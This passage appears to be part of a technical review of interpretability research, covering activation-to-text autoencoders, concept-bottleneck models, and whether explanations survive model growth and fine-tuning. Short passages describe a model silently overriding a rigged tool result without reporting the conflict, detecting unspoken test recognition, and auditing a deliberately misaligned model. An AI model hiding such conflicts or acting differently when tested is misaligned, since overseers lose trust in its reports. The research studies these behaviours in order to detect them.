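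The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used goes further, because it doesn't need a fixed list of neurons or features. A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation vector h into a passage of ordinary text and then tries to rebuild h from the text alone. A copy of the target model, the verbaliser, writes the text. A second copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads the text and produces an estimate ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for texts that keep the error small, and the team measures success as the share of variance explained:

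1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E averages over many tokens. Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its claims about broad themes were more reliable than its claims about details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

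Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the texts mainly to form hypotheses. In one test, they rigged a software tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The team confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributed to an answer. This kind of confirmation can take more resources than reading the text. The autoencoder that produces the texts also needs a new pair of trained copies for each target model, so it saves researchers' time more than computation.

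The Jacobian lens, a simpler tool, uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activations, fits a map to each group, and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, this version was better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they call the work preliminary.

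None of these tools gives a complete account of how a model works. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for one, by breaking models into understandable components and describing how they interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that this had been difficult and that the team had moved towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was proving easier. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

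Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. So the cost argument is convincing for quick readings of what a model represents, but much less convincing for explanations as detailed as the one for the bracket counter.

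### Models built to be interpretable

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable language models, builds the explanation into training. Its paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module", a bottleneck that forces every prediction to pass through concepts a person can understand. If this works, each new model comes with labels for the concepts behind its predictions, so researchers don't have to find them after training.

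The evidence so far comes from the developer, Guide Labs. *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the company's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. The company describes the module's overhead as small and constant, which would make it far lower than that of weight-sparse training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved across three orders of magnitude of training compute. *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that larger models separated concepts more cleanly, and that more training data brought those concepts closer to human ones.

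A forum post about *Steerling-8B* suggests that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts driving its decisions. The bottleneck partly addresses this, because every prediction has to go through it. But on the post's reading, the bottleneck comes after the model's last hidden layer, so the ordinary layers before it could reach a decision in some unexplained way and pass it on through a concept whose label doesn't describe the reason. Outside researchers could test this by changing individual concepts and checking whether the answers change in ways that match the labels.

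A developer who used the same labelled concepts in every generation of models would in effect carry meanings forward without the weights. Someone would still have to check that each label fits the new model.

### Checking a new explanation

Unlike an explanation inherited through function-preserving growth, a fresh interpretation has no known starting point. Researchers can only check it against other evidence from the same model.

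Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. Nobody can observe such recognition directly, so they checked whether the signs became more or less common when they should. Their tool found more signs in tests than in ordinary use, and fewer when the team made the tests more realistic. This is good evidence that the tool detects something relevant, but it doesn't show how often individual readings are wrong.

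Older findings can help test a new tool. Anthropic researchers had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans its rhymes. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the same couplet on Opus 4.6, and the text their tool produced from the activations at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts.

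If the tool had found no plan, though, the result would have been hard to interpret, because Opus 4.6 might not plan its rhymes. A carried component removes this doubt because the successor definitely contains it just after function-preserving growth. If a tool then finds no trace of the bracket counter on nested lists, the tool has missed it. Researchers could measure how often a tool misses known components before relying on it to find unknown ones. This test is limited because the components people understand are mostly simple, and a tool that reliably finds a bracket counter might still miss a plan to deceive.

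Researchers can also create known answers without carrying anything over from an earlier model, by deliberately training a fault into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a model that other researchers had made misaligned on purpose. Auditors with the new tool found the root cause more effectively than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the training data. A planted fault is more like what overseers are looking for than a bracket counter is, but it may be easier to find than an accidental one.

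### What oversight needs from an explanation

Experiments could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could grow many models and measure how often training bypasses an inherited component. They could also measure how often text translations miss a component known to be there, and test whether Guide Labs' concepts drive its models' answers.

Other disagreements are about what overseers need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Overseers need to notice mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. A tool that is usually right about themes can help even if nobody knows how the model works, because a person can investigate whatever it flags. An inherited monitor can also help while it stays accurate.

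Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a hidden aim is much harder, since a single missed mechanism can make the conclusion false. An explanation carried over from a weaker model leaves out whatever its successor has newly learned. Text translations leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained and include false claims. People who want to rule out such abilities or aims have reason to keep working towards complete explanations, even if they agree that quick readings are more useful for monitoring today's models.

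## Do copied layers keep their function after further training?

The four approaches rest on different expectations about what happens to a copied layer once training resumes. Someone who relies on inheritance expects the layer to keep roughly the same function, because the network already works and restructuring it would bring little improvement. Someone who prefers freezing expects the layer to change unless its weights are fixed, and to stay reliable if they are. Translation depends less on a particular layer keeping its function, since a map between activations might still find that function elsewhere in the network. Someone who would interpret each model afresh expects so much change that checking an old explanation takes almost as much work as finding a new one.

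Several teams have now grown language models, trained them further and looked at what became of the copies.

### Counting what growth adds

Lok grew a model trained on Wikipedia articles from 253 million to 857 million parameters by adding 36 blocks after the original 12. The new blocks were copies of the original ones, placed behind closed gates (α = 0). Lok then trained the larger model on books and, in some runs, on computer code afterward.

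The aim was to find out whether growth adds lasting capacity. The number of parameters is a poor guide to this, because many parameters can have the same effect. For example, the model f(x) = (a + b)x has two parameters, but raising either one by a small amount ε changes the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 by (ε, 2ε), so the parameters can move these outputs in only one direction. Adding a block with a gate α gives f(x) = (a + b)x + αx². Raising α by ε changes the outputs by (ε, 4ε), which no change to a or b can do, so the model gains a second direction. If the new block had computed x instead of x², it would have added no new direction.

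Functional rank is the number of such independent directions. Let J be the matrix ∂f/∂θ, with a row for each output score on a sample of text and a column for each parameter. The functional rank is then rank J. Lok proves that adding K blocks with closed gates gives

rank J(grown) = rank J(source) + K

as long as the gates' columns are independent of each other and of the old columns. The weights inside the new blocks don't count at first, because the closed gates cancel their effect. At the moment of growth, then, 604 million new parameters open only 36 new directions.

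Lok measured this on samples of 256 tokens. Each token has a score for every one of the 50,257 vocabulary entries, so each sample has 12.9 million output scores. Lok counted 36 directions for the gates, as predicted. When Lok disabled a quarter, half and three quarters of the new blocks, the count fell to 27, 18 and 9 respectively, so the measure detects blocks that contribute nothing.

The table shows the results after further training, with the range over three runs. Perplexity is measured on text the model had already learned to predict, so a rise means forgetting.

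| Further training | Weights that trained | Text tested | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Added directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | New blocks and gates | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 92.2–93.3 | 36 |
| Books, then code | New blocks and gates | Books | 28.3–28.4 | 437–481 | 36 |
| New text with some old text mixed in (replay) | All | Wikipedia | 25.9 | 125.5–127.7 | 36 |

All 36 directions survived in every run, but the model lost much of what it had learned. Its perplexity rose from 26 to 93, which means its next-token predictions became about as uncertain as a pick among 93 equally likely tokens.

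The small example shows how both can be true. The model (a + b)x + αx² has a rank of two whatever values a, b and α take, including values that make all its predictions terrible. Rank describes how a model could change from its current state, and doesn't measure whether the model still does what it did before. A developer who knows only that a grown model has "kept its capacity" therefore can't tell whether an old explanation still applies.

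The survival of the directions is also less surprising than it sounds. In a space of 12.9 million dimensions, 36 directions would hardly ever line up by accident, and Lok could compare them with at most 1,024 sampled directions from the old parameters. On a sample this short, the old model's output matrix alone could probably produce any small change in the scores if the residual stream has more than 256 dimensions. The evidence for forgetting is stronger because it comes directly from the model's predictions.

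Lok also checked whether the new blocks kept affecting the output in the same way. The 36 gates define a set of changes they can make to the output scores, and the angles between two such sets measure how much the sets differ. The angles are all zero for identical sets and all between 85 and 90 degrees for random sets of this size. Between the model trained on books and the same model after training on code, the median angle was about 86 degrees, and only about five of the 36 angles were below 80. The blocks differed even more from their state at the moment of growth, when they were still exact copies. The books model came from a single run, but the result was similar for all three code runs.

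The copied blocks kept some of their original similarity to one another after further training. Lok used a second measure, effective rank, which discounts directions that overlap. At the moment of growth, it was 28.8 for the 36 copied blocks, against 35.7 for blocks with random weights, because several copies of the same block behave similarly. After training on new text, it had risen only to about 31.

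### Why frozen weights did not save the old skill

In the first row of the table, every original weight was frozen. The 12 old layers therefore gave the same output for a Wikipedia article after training as before it. But the model doesn't predict from that output directly. If h is the residual stream after the old layers, the grown model computes its scores from

h + α₁B₁ + α₂B₂ + … + α₃₆B₃₆

where each B is what a new block writes. At first all the gates are zero and only h is left. Training on books opened them, and the blocks learned to write whatever made books easier to predict. They write on Wikipedia articles too, and no Wikipedia text in the training data penalised them for getting in the way.

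Closing the gates again would undo the damage, because a closed gate cancels a block's output even after the block has trained. Since the old weights are unchanged, the model would then behave exactly like the source on every input. Its perplexity on Wikipedia would return to 25.9, and any valid explanation of the source would apply to it again. But the model would also lose all its new skills. A developer could open and close the gates depending on the kind of text, but would in effect be running two models that share their lower layers.

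Closing the gates does not work in the other two cases. The new blocks stored what the model knew about books, and training on code overwrote it, so closing the gates would restore only the Wikipedia model. In the replay run, training had changed the old weights themselves.

Developers normally use replay to prevent forgetting, but in that run the model forgot more with replay than with frozen weights. Lok deliberately set up the run as a case of a destroyed function, with an objective that conflicted with the old one, and tried only one proportion of old text, so the result isn't evidence that replay fails in general. All the grown models also descend from one 253-million-parameter source, so nobody knows how much the numbers would differ for another source or a much larger one.

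### Replacing a layer with its relative

Lok's old layers could not change. In *UpLoop*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let all the layers train after copying them, which is closer to how developers usually grow models. They mainly wanted to train looped models, which run a block of layers more than once on each token, without using more computation than an ordinary model needs.

The growth took place in two steps. A model with four layers, call them 1 to 4, first became one with eight by stacking: 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4. The team then kept the first two and last two layers and replaced the middle four with three copies of themselves. This gives 16 layers in the order

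1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4

so that every layer has three relatives with the same ancestor, and its neighbours are never among them. The second step came after 23% of the training data. For the remaining 77%, nearly 29 billion tokens in the 370-million-parameter model, the copies trained independently. During the last part of this period, the model ran its four middle layers twice.

The team compared weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for large unrelated ones. Layers copied from the same source in the second growth step started at 1 and ended at 0.383 after further training. The average for all other pairs was 0.024. Some of those pairs had been copied from the same source in the first growth step, so layers with no common source are probably even closer to 0.

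The figure of 0.383 compares two copies with each other, but someone with an old explanation of the source layer wants to know how far each copy has moved from the source. For a rough estimate, suppose each copy, scaled to length 1, is cs + d, where s is the source layer's weights, also scaled to length 1, and d is the copy's own drift. If the drifts are unrelated to s and to each other, each copy's similarity to the source is c, and the similarity between two copies is c². Since c² = 0.383, c is about 0.62. If the copies drifted partly in the same direction, they are further from the source than this.

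Similar weights need not mean similar functions, so Liang and colleagues also tested what the layers do. They chose a target layer from the middle block and ran a different layer on the target's own input. Then they used the second layer's output in place of the target's, rescaled at each token to the size of the original. In symbols, if h is the input, t the target and r the replacement, the model receives

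r(h) × ‖t(h)‖ / ‖r(h)‖

instead of t(h). The team did this separately for the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer, and recorded how much the loss on the next token rose.

| Replacement layer | Rise in loss, attention | Rise in loss, feed-forward |
|---|---|---|
| Same ancestor as the target | 0.0288 | 0.0545 |
| Different ancestor | 0.0985 | 0.0979 |

Replacing a layer's attention with a relative's raises the loss less than a third as much as using an unrelated layer's. For feed-forward parts, it raises the loss a little over half as much. Relatives sit at least four layers apart, so the difference must come from their shared origin or their positions in the repeating order, rather than from neighbouring layers doing similar work. Replacing half of one layer out of 16 with a relative's still raises the loss by 0.0545, which lowers the probability of the correct token by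 about 5% on average.

It's harder to tell how much of their function the copied layers keep. The natural comparison would be the damage from deleting the target's output altogether. If that were only 0.1, an unrelated layer would be as bad as no layer. Self-repair could also make every substitution look less harmful than it should, particularly here, because the team replaced the output only in the middle block's first pass and the second pass could make up for some of the damage. The results come from one 370-million-parameter model and one random seed. They support ranking related layers above unrelated ones as substitutes more than they support any absolute claim about how much function the copies kept.

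If the difference between the two parts of a layer holds in other models, explanations of attention heads may survive copying better than explanations of neurons. The explanation of the bracket counter may then be more likely to survive, because the circuit consists mostly of attention heads.

### Blocks that can trade places

Larger models show the same pattern on a coarser scale. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on about 200 and 400 billion tokens, respectively. Each model began with four layers and grew by copying four at a time, until the smaller model had 32 layers and the larger had 24. The team chose which layers to copy in two ways. MIDAS, an existing method, copies the block of four layers nearest the middle of the model. LIDAS, their own variant, copies the four layers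 around the exact middle, even if they belong to two different blocks. The copies start with the weights and optimiser averages of the original layers, then train freely. For comparison, the team also trained a model of each size at full depth from the start.

They then rearranged the layers of the finished 1.7-billion-parameter models, without retraining, and tested the models on predicting the last word of a passage and on giving the value of a variable after a list of assignments.

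Swapping two neighbouring layers did little harm to either kind of model, except near the input. Swapping longer stretches soon ruined the ordinary model, but the grown models lost comparatively little when the stretches were four layers long. With stretches of eight layers swapped in the middle, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, while the grown models still did. Reversing the order of four consecutive layers damaged the grown models far more than swapping did, especially when the four layers crossed the boundary between two blocks.

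The layers' origins explain much of this. Both growth methods produce the repeating order 1 2 3 4 1 2 3 4, as in the smaller model above. Swapping two neighbouring stretches of four puts each layer where another copy of the same original layer used to be, so the repeating order stays the same. A reversal produces 4 3 2 1 and puts most layers where a copy of a different original used to be. The swap therefore repeats the substitution test with eight layers replaced at once by other copies of the same originals, and the grown models mostly pass it.

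Each position in the cycle also had a recognisable role. In the middle of the grown models, attention contributed least to the residual stream in the first layer of each block and most in the last. Skipping the second layer disturbed later computation more than skipping any other layer in the block, and the effect was often strongest in the next layer. The third layer drew directly on the output of almost every earlier layer, so Kapl and colleagues suggested that it gathers information. They found similar cycles with blocks of three and eight layers, so the pattern comes from the method of growth and isn't specific to blocks of four. Feed-forward weights also stayed similar across blocks, whereas in the ordinary model the similarity was close to zero.

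This gives some support to inheritance, because a researcher who had explained the third layer of the original four-layer model would have a reasonable first guess about what layers 7, 11 and 15 of the successor do. However, the description "gathers information from earlier layers" is so loose that it would fit two heads that gather entirely different things.

There is also direct evidence that the copies took on new work. For each layer, the team trained a small map that converts the residual stream at that depth into a prediction, showing what the model would answer if it stopped there. On the variable task, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18. The grown models' accuracy kept rising until the last layer, and their provisional answers in late layers differed more from their final ones than the ordinary model's did. Later layers in an ordinary pre-norm model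 often add little, as its growing residual stream would suggest, but in the grown models the final answer depended on them. The results were less clear at 360 million parameters, where on one of two datasets the LIDAS model made no more use of its late layers than the ordinary one.

In a 24-layer model grown from a four-layer one, a copied layer can't be doing only what its source layer did. The smaller model had to go from reading the input to predicting a token in four layers. Copies in the middle of the larger model receive a stream that earlier layers have already processed, and later layers process it further.

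### Running a copied block twice

If neighbouring copies have kept a common function, one of them should be able to work on its own output. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Growing to Looping* by running a middle block of four layers in grown models more than once. Although these models had not been trained to loop, an extra pass improved their accuracy on several simple reasoning tasks and as much as doubled it on one that involves copying words. Most of the gain came from the first repetition. Two repetitions usually gave the best result, and further ones often lowered accuracy. The ordinary model rarely benefited from repetition.

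This is some of the better evidence that copied blocks keep something in common. A block's output has to be in a form that the same block can use, as one would expect if it had trained next to near-copies of itself. But the gains are limited to a few artificial tasks and don't show which computation the blocks share.

The same team compared grown models with looped ones, whose repeated layers share weights by design. In both, the attention layers' contributions rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, late layers mattered more than in an ordinary model, and one layer in every four drew on most of the layers before it. The grown models developed this pattern even though their layers could have diverged.

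The one clear difference was that swapping even a single pair of middle layers badly damaged a model made only of one four-layer block run six times. A looped model with four separate layers at each end was as robust as the grown one. Kapl and colleagues conclude that growth lets the first and last layers specialise, while the middle behaves like a looser version of a loop. If they are right, an old explanation should carry over best to copies in the middle of the network and worst to those near the input and output, where layers have the most distinct functions.

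### Copied experts after upcycling

Copies in a mixture of experts have an advantage over copies at a new depth because each expert sits where the dense layer was and receives the same residual stream, though only for some tokens. The evidence is mixed on whether these copies stay closer to their source as a result.

At one extreme, *DeRS* (2025) reports that trained experts remained extremely similar to the original feed-forward layer. The paper writes each expert's weights as

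W_i = W_base + Δ_i

where W_base is the dense layer and Δ_i is a minor adjustment, small and redundant enough to compress. If experts always behaved like this, an explanation of the dense layer would be a very good starting point for all of them.

In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the experts in Mixtral, an open mixture-of-experts model, with each other and with the feed-forward layers of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company. Similarity was mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between two experts in the same layer, and about 0.6 between an expert and the dense layer. In two models whose experts were trained from scratch, similarities were close to zero.

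Mixtral's developers have not said how they trained it, but these numbers are what upcycling from a model like Mistral 7B would produce. If copies drift independently, the similarity between two of them should be the square of their similarity to the source, so 0.6 to the source would give 0.36 between copies. The estimate for the copied layers in *UpLoop* was also about 0.6. This match may well be a coincidence, since similarity falls with longer training and higher learning rates, and *DeRS* shows that it can stay much higher.

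The order of the neurons is also useful evidence. Lo and colleagues reordered one expert's neurons to match another's as closely as possible. The best order was unrelated to the original in the models trained from scratch, but close to it in Mixtral, with a rank correlation of 0.75. So if someone had explained neuron 500 of the dense layer, neuron 500 of each expert would be the place to look for a neuron derived from it.

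Low similarity between weights doesn't prove that a function has been lost. Lo and colleagues found that in Grok-1, one of the two models trained from scratch, the experts had unrelated weights but produced very similar outputs, at least on the short text examined.

How far experts diverge depends partly on what they train on. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) compared how training changed two copied experts, one meant for biomedical text and the other for legal text. With plain copying, the similarity between the two sets of changes was 36.83%, so the experts had partly changed in the same way. When each expert learned only from its own domain, the similarity was below 1%, although the starting weights were the same. Shared changes help researchers by keeping the experts alike, but they also move all of them away from the layer that someone explained. The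 router also affects how far experts diverge. In *Router Upcycling* (2025), a different router design lowered the similarity between experts' outputs by about 2 to 4% in the layers the paper highlights.

A copied layer can also go unused. In one of the models that *Drop-Upcycling* (2025) examined, the router always selected the same two experts in each layer and used the others little or not at all. Balancing the load within each layer prevented this but made no significant difference to the model's performance. An explained neuron in one of the unused experts might keep almost exactly the same weights and yet have no effect on the model's output. The paper's method replaces part of each copy with random weights. This produced experts with clear specialities, such as Japanese text or program code, but destroyed some of what had been copied.

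### Copied experts can be easier to read

Further training may make a layer's neurons easier to interpret even as it changes them. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues tested this in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) with models trained to predict moves in written records of chess games. Chess is convenient because the correct labels are known. There are 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, so 768 statements like "there is a white knight on this square" can describe any position.

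The team scored one layer of each model from 0 to 1 on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single neuron whose activation best predicted whether each statement was true, then averaged the quality of those predictions. For reconstruction, they tried to rebuild the whole board using only neurons that were right at least 95% of the time when they signalled a statement.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
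|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| Mixture of experts, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| Mixture of experts, upcycled from a dense model | 0.428 | 0.840 |

The last two rows are the most relevant comparison, because both models use the team's own design, MoE-X, which encourages few neurons to be active at once, and both have the same number of neurons. The mixtures have more neurons than the dense models, which gives them more chances of a good match. The upcycled mixture was far better at reconstruction than the one trained from scratch, which Yang and colleagues attribute to training time. With two of eight experts active on each token, an expert that starts from scratch gets only about a quarter of the training that a dense layer would get, while a copied expert starts with everything the dense layer had already learned.

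These scores describe a whole layer, so they don't show whether the neuron that signalled a white knight in the dense model still does so in any of the experts, or whether a different neuron now does. A layer could become easier to interpret even if none of the labels written for the original layer still applied.

### From related layers to explained components

Copied layers stay similar after further training, but they don't keep their exact role. Long after copying, their weights are still alike, they can stand in for one another with a modest loss of performance, and blocks of them can trade places. However, every substitution did some harm, late copies took on work that the source never did, and Lok's new blocks ended up changing the output in almost entirely different ways than they had at first. An old explanation of a copied layer therefore has to be checked before it is carried over,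 but it seems worth having as a hypothesis. Researchers can use it to decide where to look first, so they don't seem to have to interpret each successor from nothing.

These experiments measured similarity averaged over whole layers, blocks or experts, and none followed a component that anyone had already explained. An average of 0.6 could come from a layer in which one circuit is unchanged and another is gone. The circuits the model uses most might change least, because damaging them would immediately raise the loss, or they might equally be the ones that training improves first.

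The missing experiment wouldn't be difficult. Someone could grow the small Python model that contains the bracket counter, continue training all its weights, and check at intervals whether it still failed on long lists at the length kv/n predicts. If the successor closed nested lists correctly but no longer made that mistake, it would have kept the skill but replaced the mechanism, and none of the measures above would have revealed the change.

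## Do features keep their meaning after further training?

When a developer continues training a model without changing its architecture, every neuron in the later model has an obvious counterpart in the earlier one. There are also no copied layers that could diverge or new blocks that could interfere with old ones, so this is the cleanest setting for testing whether an explanation still holds. It is also the most common setting, because developers train nearly all language models in stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, and fine-tuning turns that into a chat model or a specialized model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training rewards the good ones.

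After further training, a feature might keep both its direction and its meaning. Its direction might move while its meaning stays the same, in which case the old description still applies but any probe or steering vector needs refitting. Or the direction might stay the same while the model uses it differently, in which case the description needs rewriting. The usual methods do not distinguish these cases very well.

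### Reading a new model with an old dictionary

The simplest method is to freeze an SAE trained on the earlier model and run it on the later model's activations. Each feature then stands for the same direction at every checkpoint (saved copy of the model), so researchers can compare its activations on the same text.

Researchers using a frozen SAE can mistake a feature that has changed direction for one that has disappeared. Suppose a feature represents Python comments, and the model writes it into the residual stream with strength 3 inside every comment. The SAE measures the stream along the feature's old direction and counts the feature as active above a threshold of 2. If training rotates the direction by an angle θ, the measurement becomes 3 cos θ. At 40 degrees this is 2.3, so the feature looks weaker. At 60 degrees it is 1.5, so the feature seems to have disappeared. But the model may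 still represent comments as clearly as before, with its later layers adjusted to the new direction.

Like a translated dictionary, a frozen one has no entry for new features, and the reconstruction error may hardly change when a rare one appears. If the stream's total variance is 100 and a new feature has strength 3 on one token in a hundred, the feature adds only about 0.01 × 3² = 0.09 to the variance. An SAE that missed it completely would leave less than 0.1 percentage points more variance unexplained. If the new direction overlaps with an old one, the old feature will activate on the new inputs, and its label won't fit them.

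Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the starting model and all its later checkpoints. The SAE can then include features that appear late in training. But it still gives each feature only one direction, so a feature whose direction changes during training will look like one feature that fades and another that grows.

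### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If x₁ and x₂ are the two models' activations at the same token, it computes

z = max(0, E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + e)

x̂₁ = D₁z + d₁

x̂₂ = D₂z + d₂

The feature activations z are common to both models, but feature i writes column i of D₁ in one and column i of D₂ in the other. The two columns can point in different directions, so a rotated feature causes no difficulty. To find out which model a feature belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its columns, L₁ and L₂:

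L₂ / (L₁ + L₂)

A value near 0 suggests that only the earlier model has the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only the later model has it, and a value around 0.5 suggests that both models have it.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this comparison can make old features look new. The original crosscoder keeps features sparse with a penalty equal to each feature's activation times L₁ + L₂. Suppose both models represent a concept with activation 1 and length 1. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or two separate features, one for each model. Training can therefore settle on either, and if it settles on separate features, fine-tuning appears to have deleted one concept and created another.

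Weak features cause a similar error. Suppose a concept has length 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, with an activation of 1 and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length. Keeping the base model's column adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while dropping it adds a squared error of only 0.1² = 0.01. Training therefore drops the column, and a concept that fine-tuning only strengthened appears new.

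Minder and colleagues looked for these errors in a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In it, 3,176 features appeared to belong only to the chat model. The team measured how much of each feature was present in the base model's activations and found that most were not specific to the chat model. They then replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, which favours one shared feature over two separate ones. Most of the chat-only features in this version were genuine, including features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of request that the model refuses. So chat training seems to add some features, though many fewer than the first crosscoder's results suggested.

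Even in the improved crosscoder's equations, each feature has one activation for both models. A single shared feature therefore cannot represent a direction that stays the same but becomes active on different text, so the crosscoder has to split the direction into two features.

### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a third method, called SAE-Track. They train an SAE on one checkpoint, use it as the starting point for an SAE on the next, and repeat this to the end of training. Activations change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each new SAE needs less than a twentieth of the first one's training, and each feature's direction can shift along with the model. But features with the same number in different SAEs may not have the same meaning, because the number shows only that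 one was trained from the other. If a new concept appears, an existing feature has to change its meaning to represent it.

Researchers can also train the SAEs separately and match features by their behaviour. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) counts a feature as persisting if its activations correlate above 0.8 with those of some feature in the later model. By this standard, most features of a small Python model disappeared during fine-tuning. This count is hard to interpret because some features would fail to match even without further training. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs.

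The table shows what each method should show for three kinds of change.

| Change in the model | Frozen SAE | Crosscoder | SAE-Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction moves but keeps its meaning | The feature weakens or vanishes | One feature with two directions | The same feature with a new direction |
| A direction stays but becomes active on new text | The same feature, active on new text | Two features, one for each model | The same feature, active on new text |
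| A new feature appears | Nothing, or an old feature with the wrong label | A feature of the later model only | An old feature that changes its meaning |

### Directions that drift during pretraining

Xu and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-410M, a model whose developers released 154 checkpoints from its pretraining. They described each feature by reading the passages where it was most active. Features for a single token, such as "century", often existed from the start and kept their meaning. Others began as noise and gradually came to represent a concept. For example, a feature for user authentication was active on the word "authentication" and the function name "getRole()". A third group changed from one recognisable meaning to another.

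The team counted a feature as formed once it had a meaning that lasted until the end of training. They then measured the cosine similarity between each feature's direction at every checkpoint and its final direction. For most features, the similarity started low, rose quickly and levelled off late in training. Many features kept changing direction well after they had formed, which makes them the best example of a direction changing while its meaning stays the same. An early explanation of such a feature could still be used, but a probe built on the old direction would gradually stop working.

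Xu and colleagues plot this drift but give no overall figure for its size. Some of the movement may come from retraining the SAE, though their checks suggest that the gradual convergence is real. They also judged a feature's meaning by its strongest activations, so they could have missed changes in its weaker ones.

Word embeddings can be compared across training without an SAE. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that many linguistic properties were as visible in the embeddings after about 15% of training as they ever became, but the embeddings kept shifting substantially. The words that drew closest together in this later period were inflected forms of rare nouns, so at least some of the drift reflected further learning. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) found a similar delay in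 Pythia models. Their learning of word forms levelled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens, but their embeddings settled towards their final directions only after 100 billion.

A feature can also lose importance while keeping its meaning. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They estimated how much each feature helped the model choose a verb that agreed with its subject, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect.

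| Feature | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about the same. The most important features at 4 and 286 billion tokens were mostly the same, but many others mattered at only one of the two points. A complete explanation of verb agreement at 4 billion tokens would therefore have become partly wrong by the end, even though a grammar test would have shown no change. Bayazit and colleagues used the kind of penalty that Minder and colleagues criticise, so their results may overstate how many features are specific to one checkpoint.

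### Neurons that take turns

Labels on individual neurons may be less durable than labels on features. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop, through the pretraining of OpenCoder-1.5B. For each construct, Wilam found the 5% of feed-forward neurons (7,373 of 147,456) that responded most to its keyword in its grammatical role, compared with the same word in a comment or string. When Wilam repeated the measurement at the same checkpoint with a second set of prompts, the two sets of neurons overlapped by 84%, so turnover of up to 16% between checkpoints could be noise. Few of the other studies have as clear a baseline.

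The model learned the grammar early in training. Its loss on 16 constructs that determine the next token, such as a "for" statement, which requires a colon, stopped falling within the first 4% of training. But the set of neurons for each of the 169 constructs never stabilized. Near the end of training, about 30% of a construct's neurons still changed over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, in addition to the 16% that changed because of noise.

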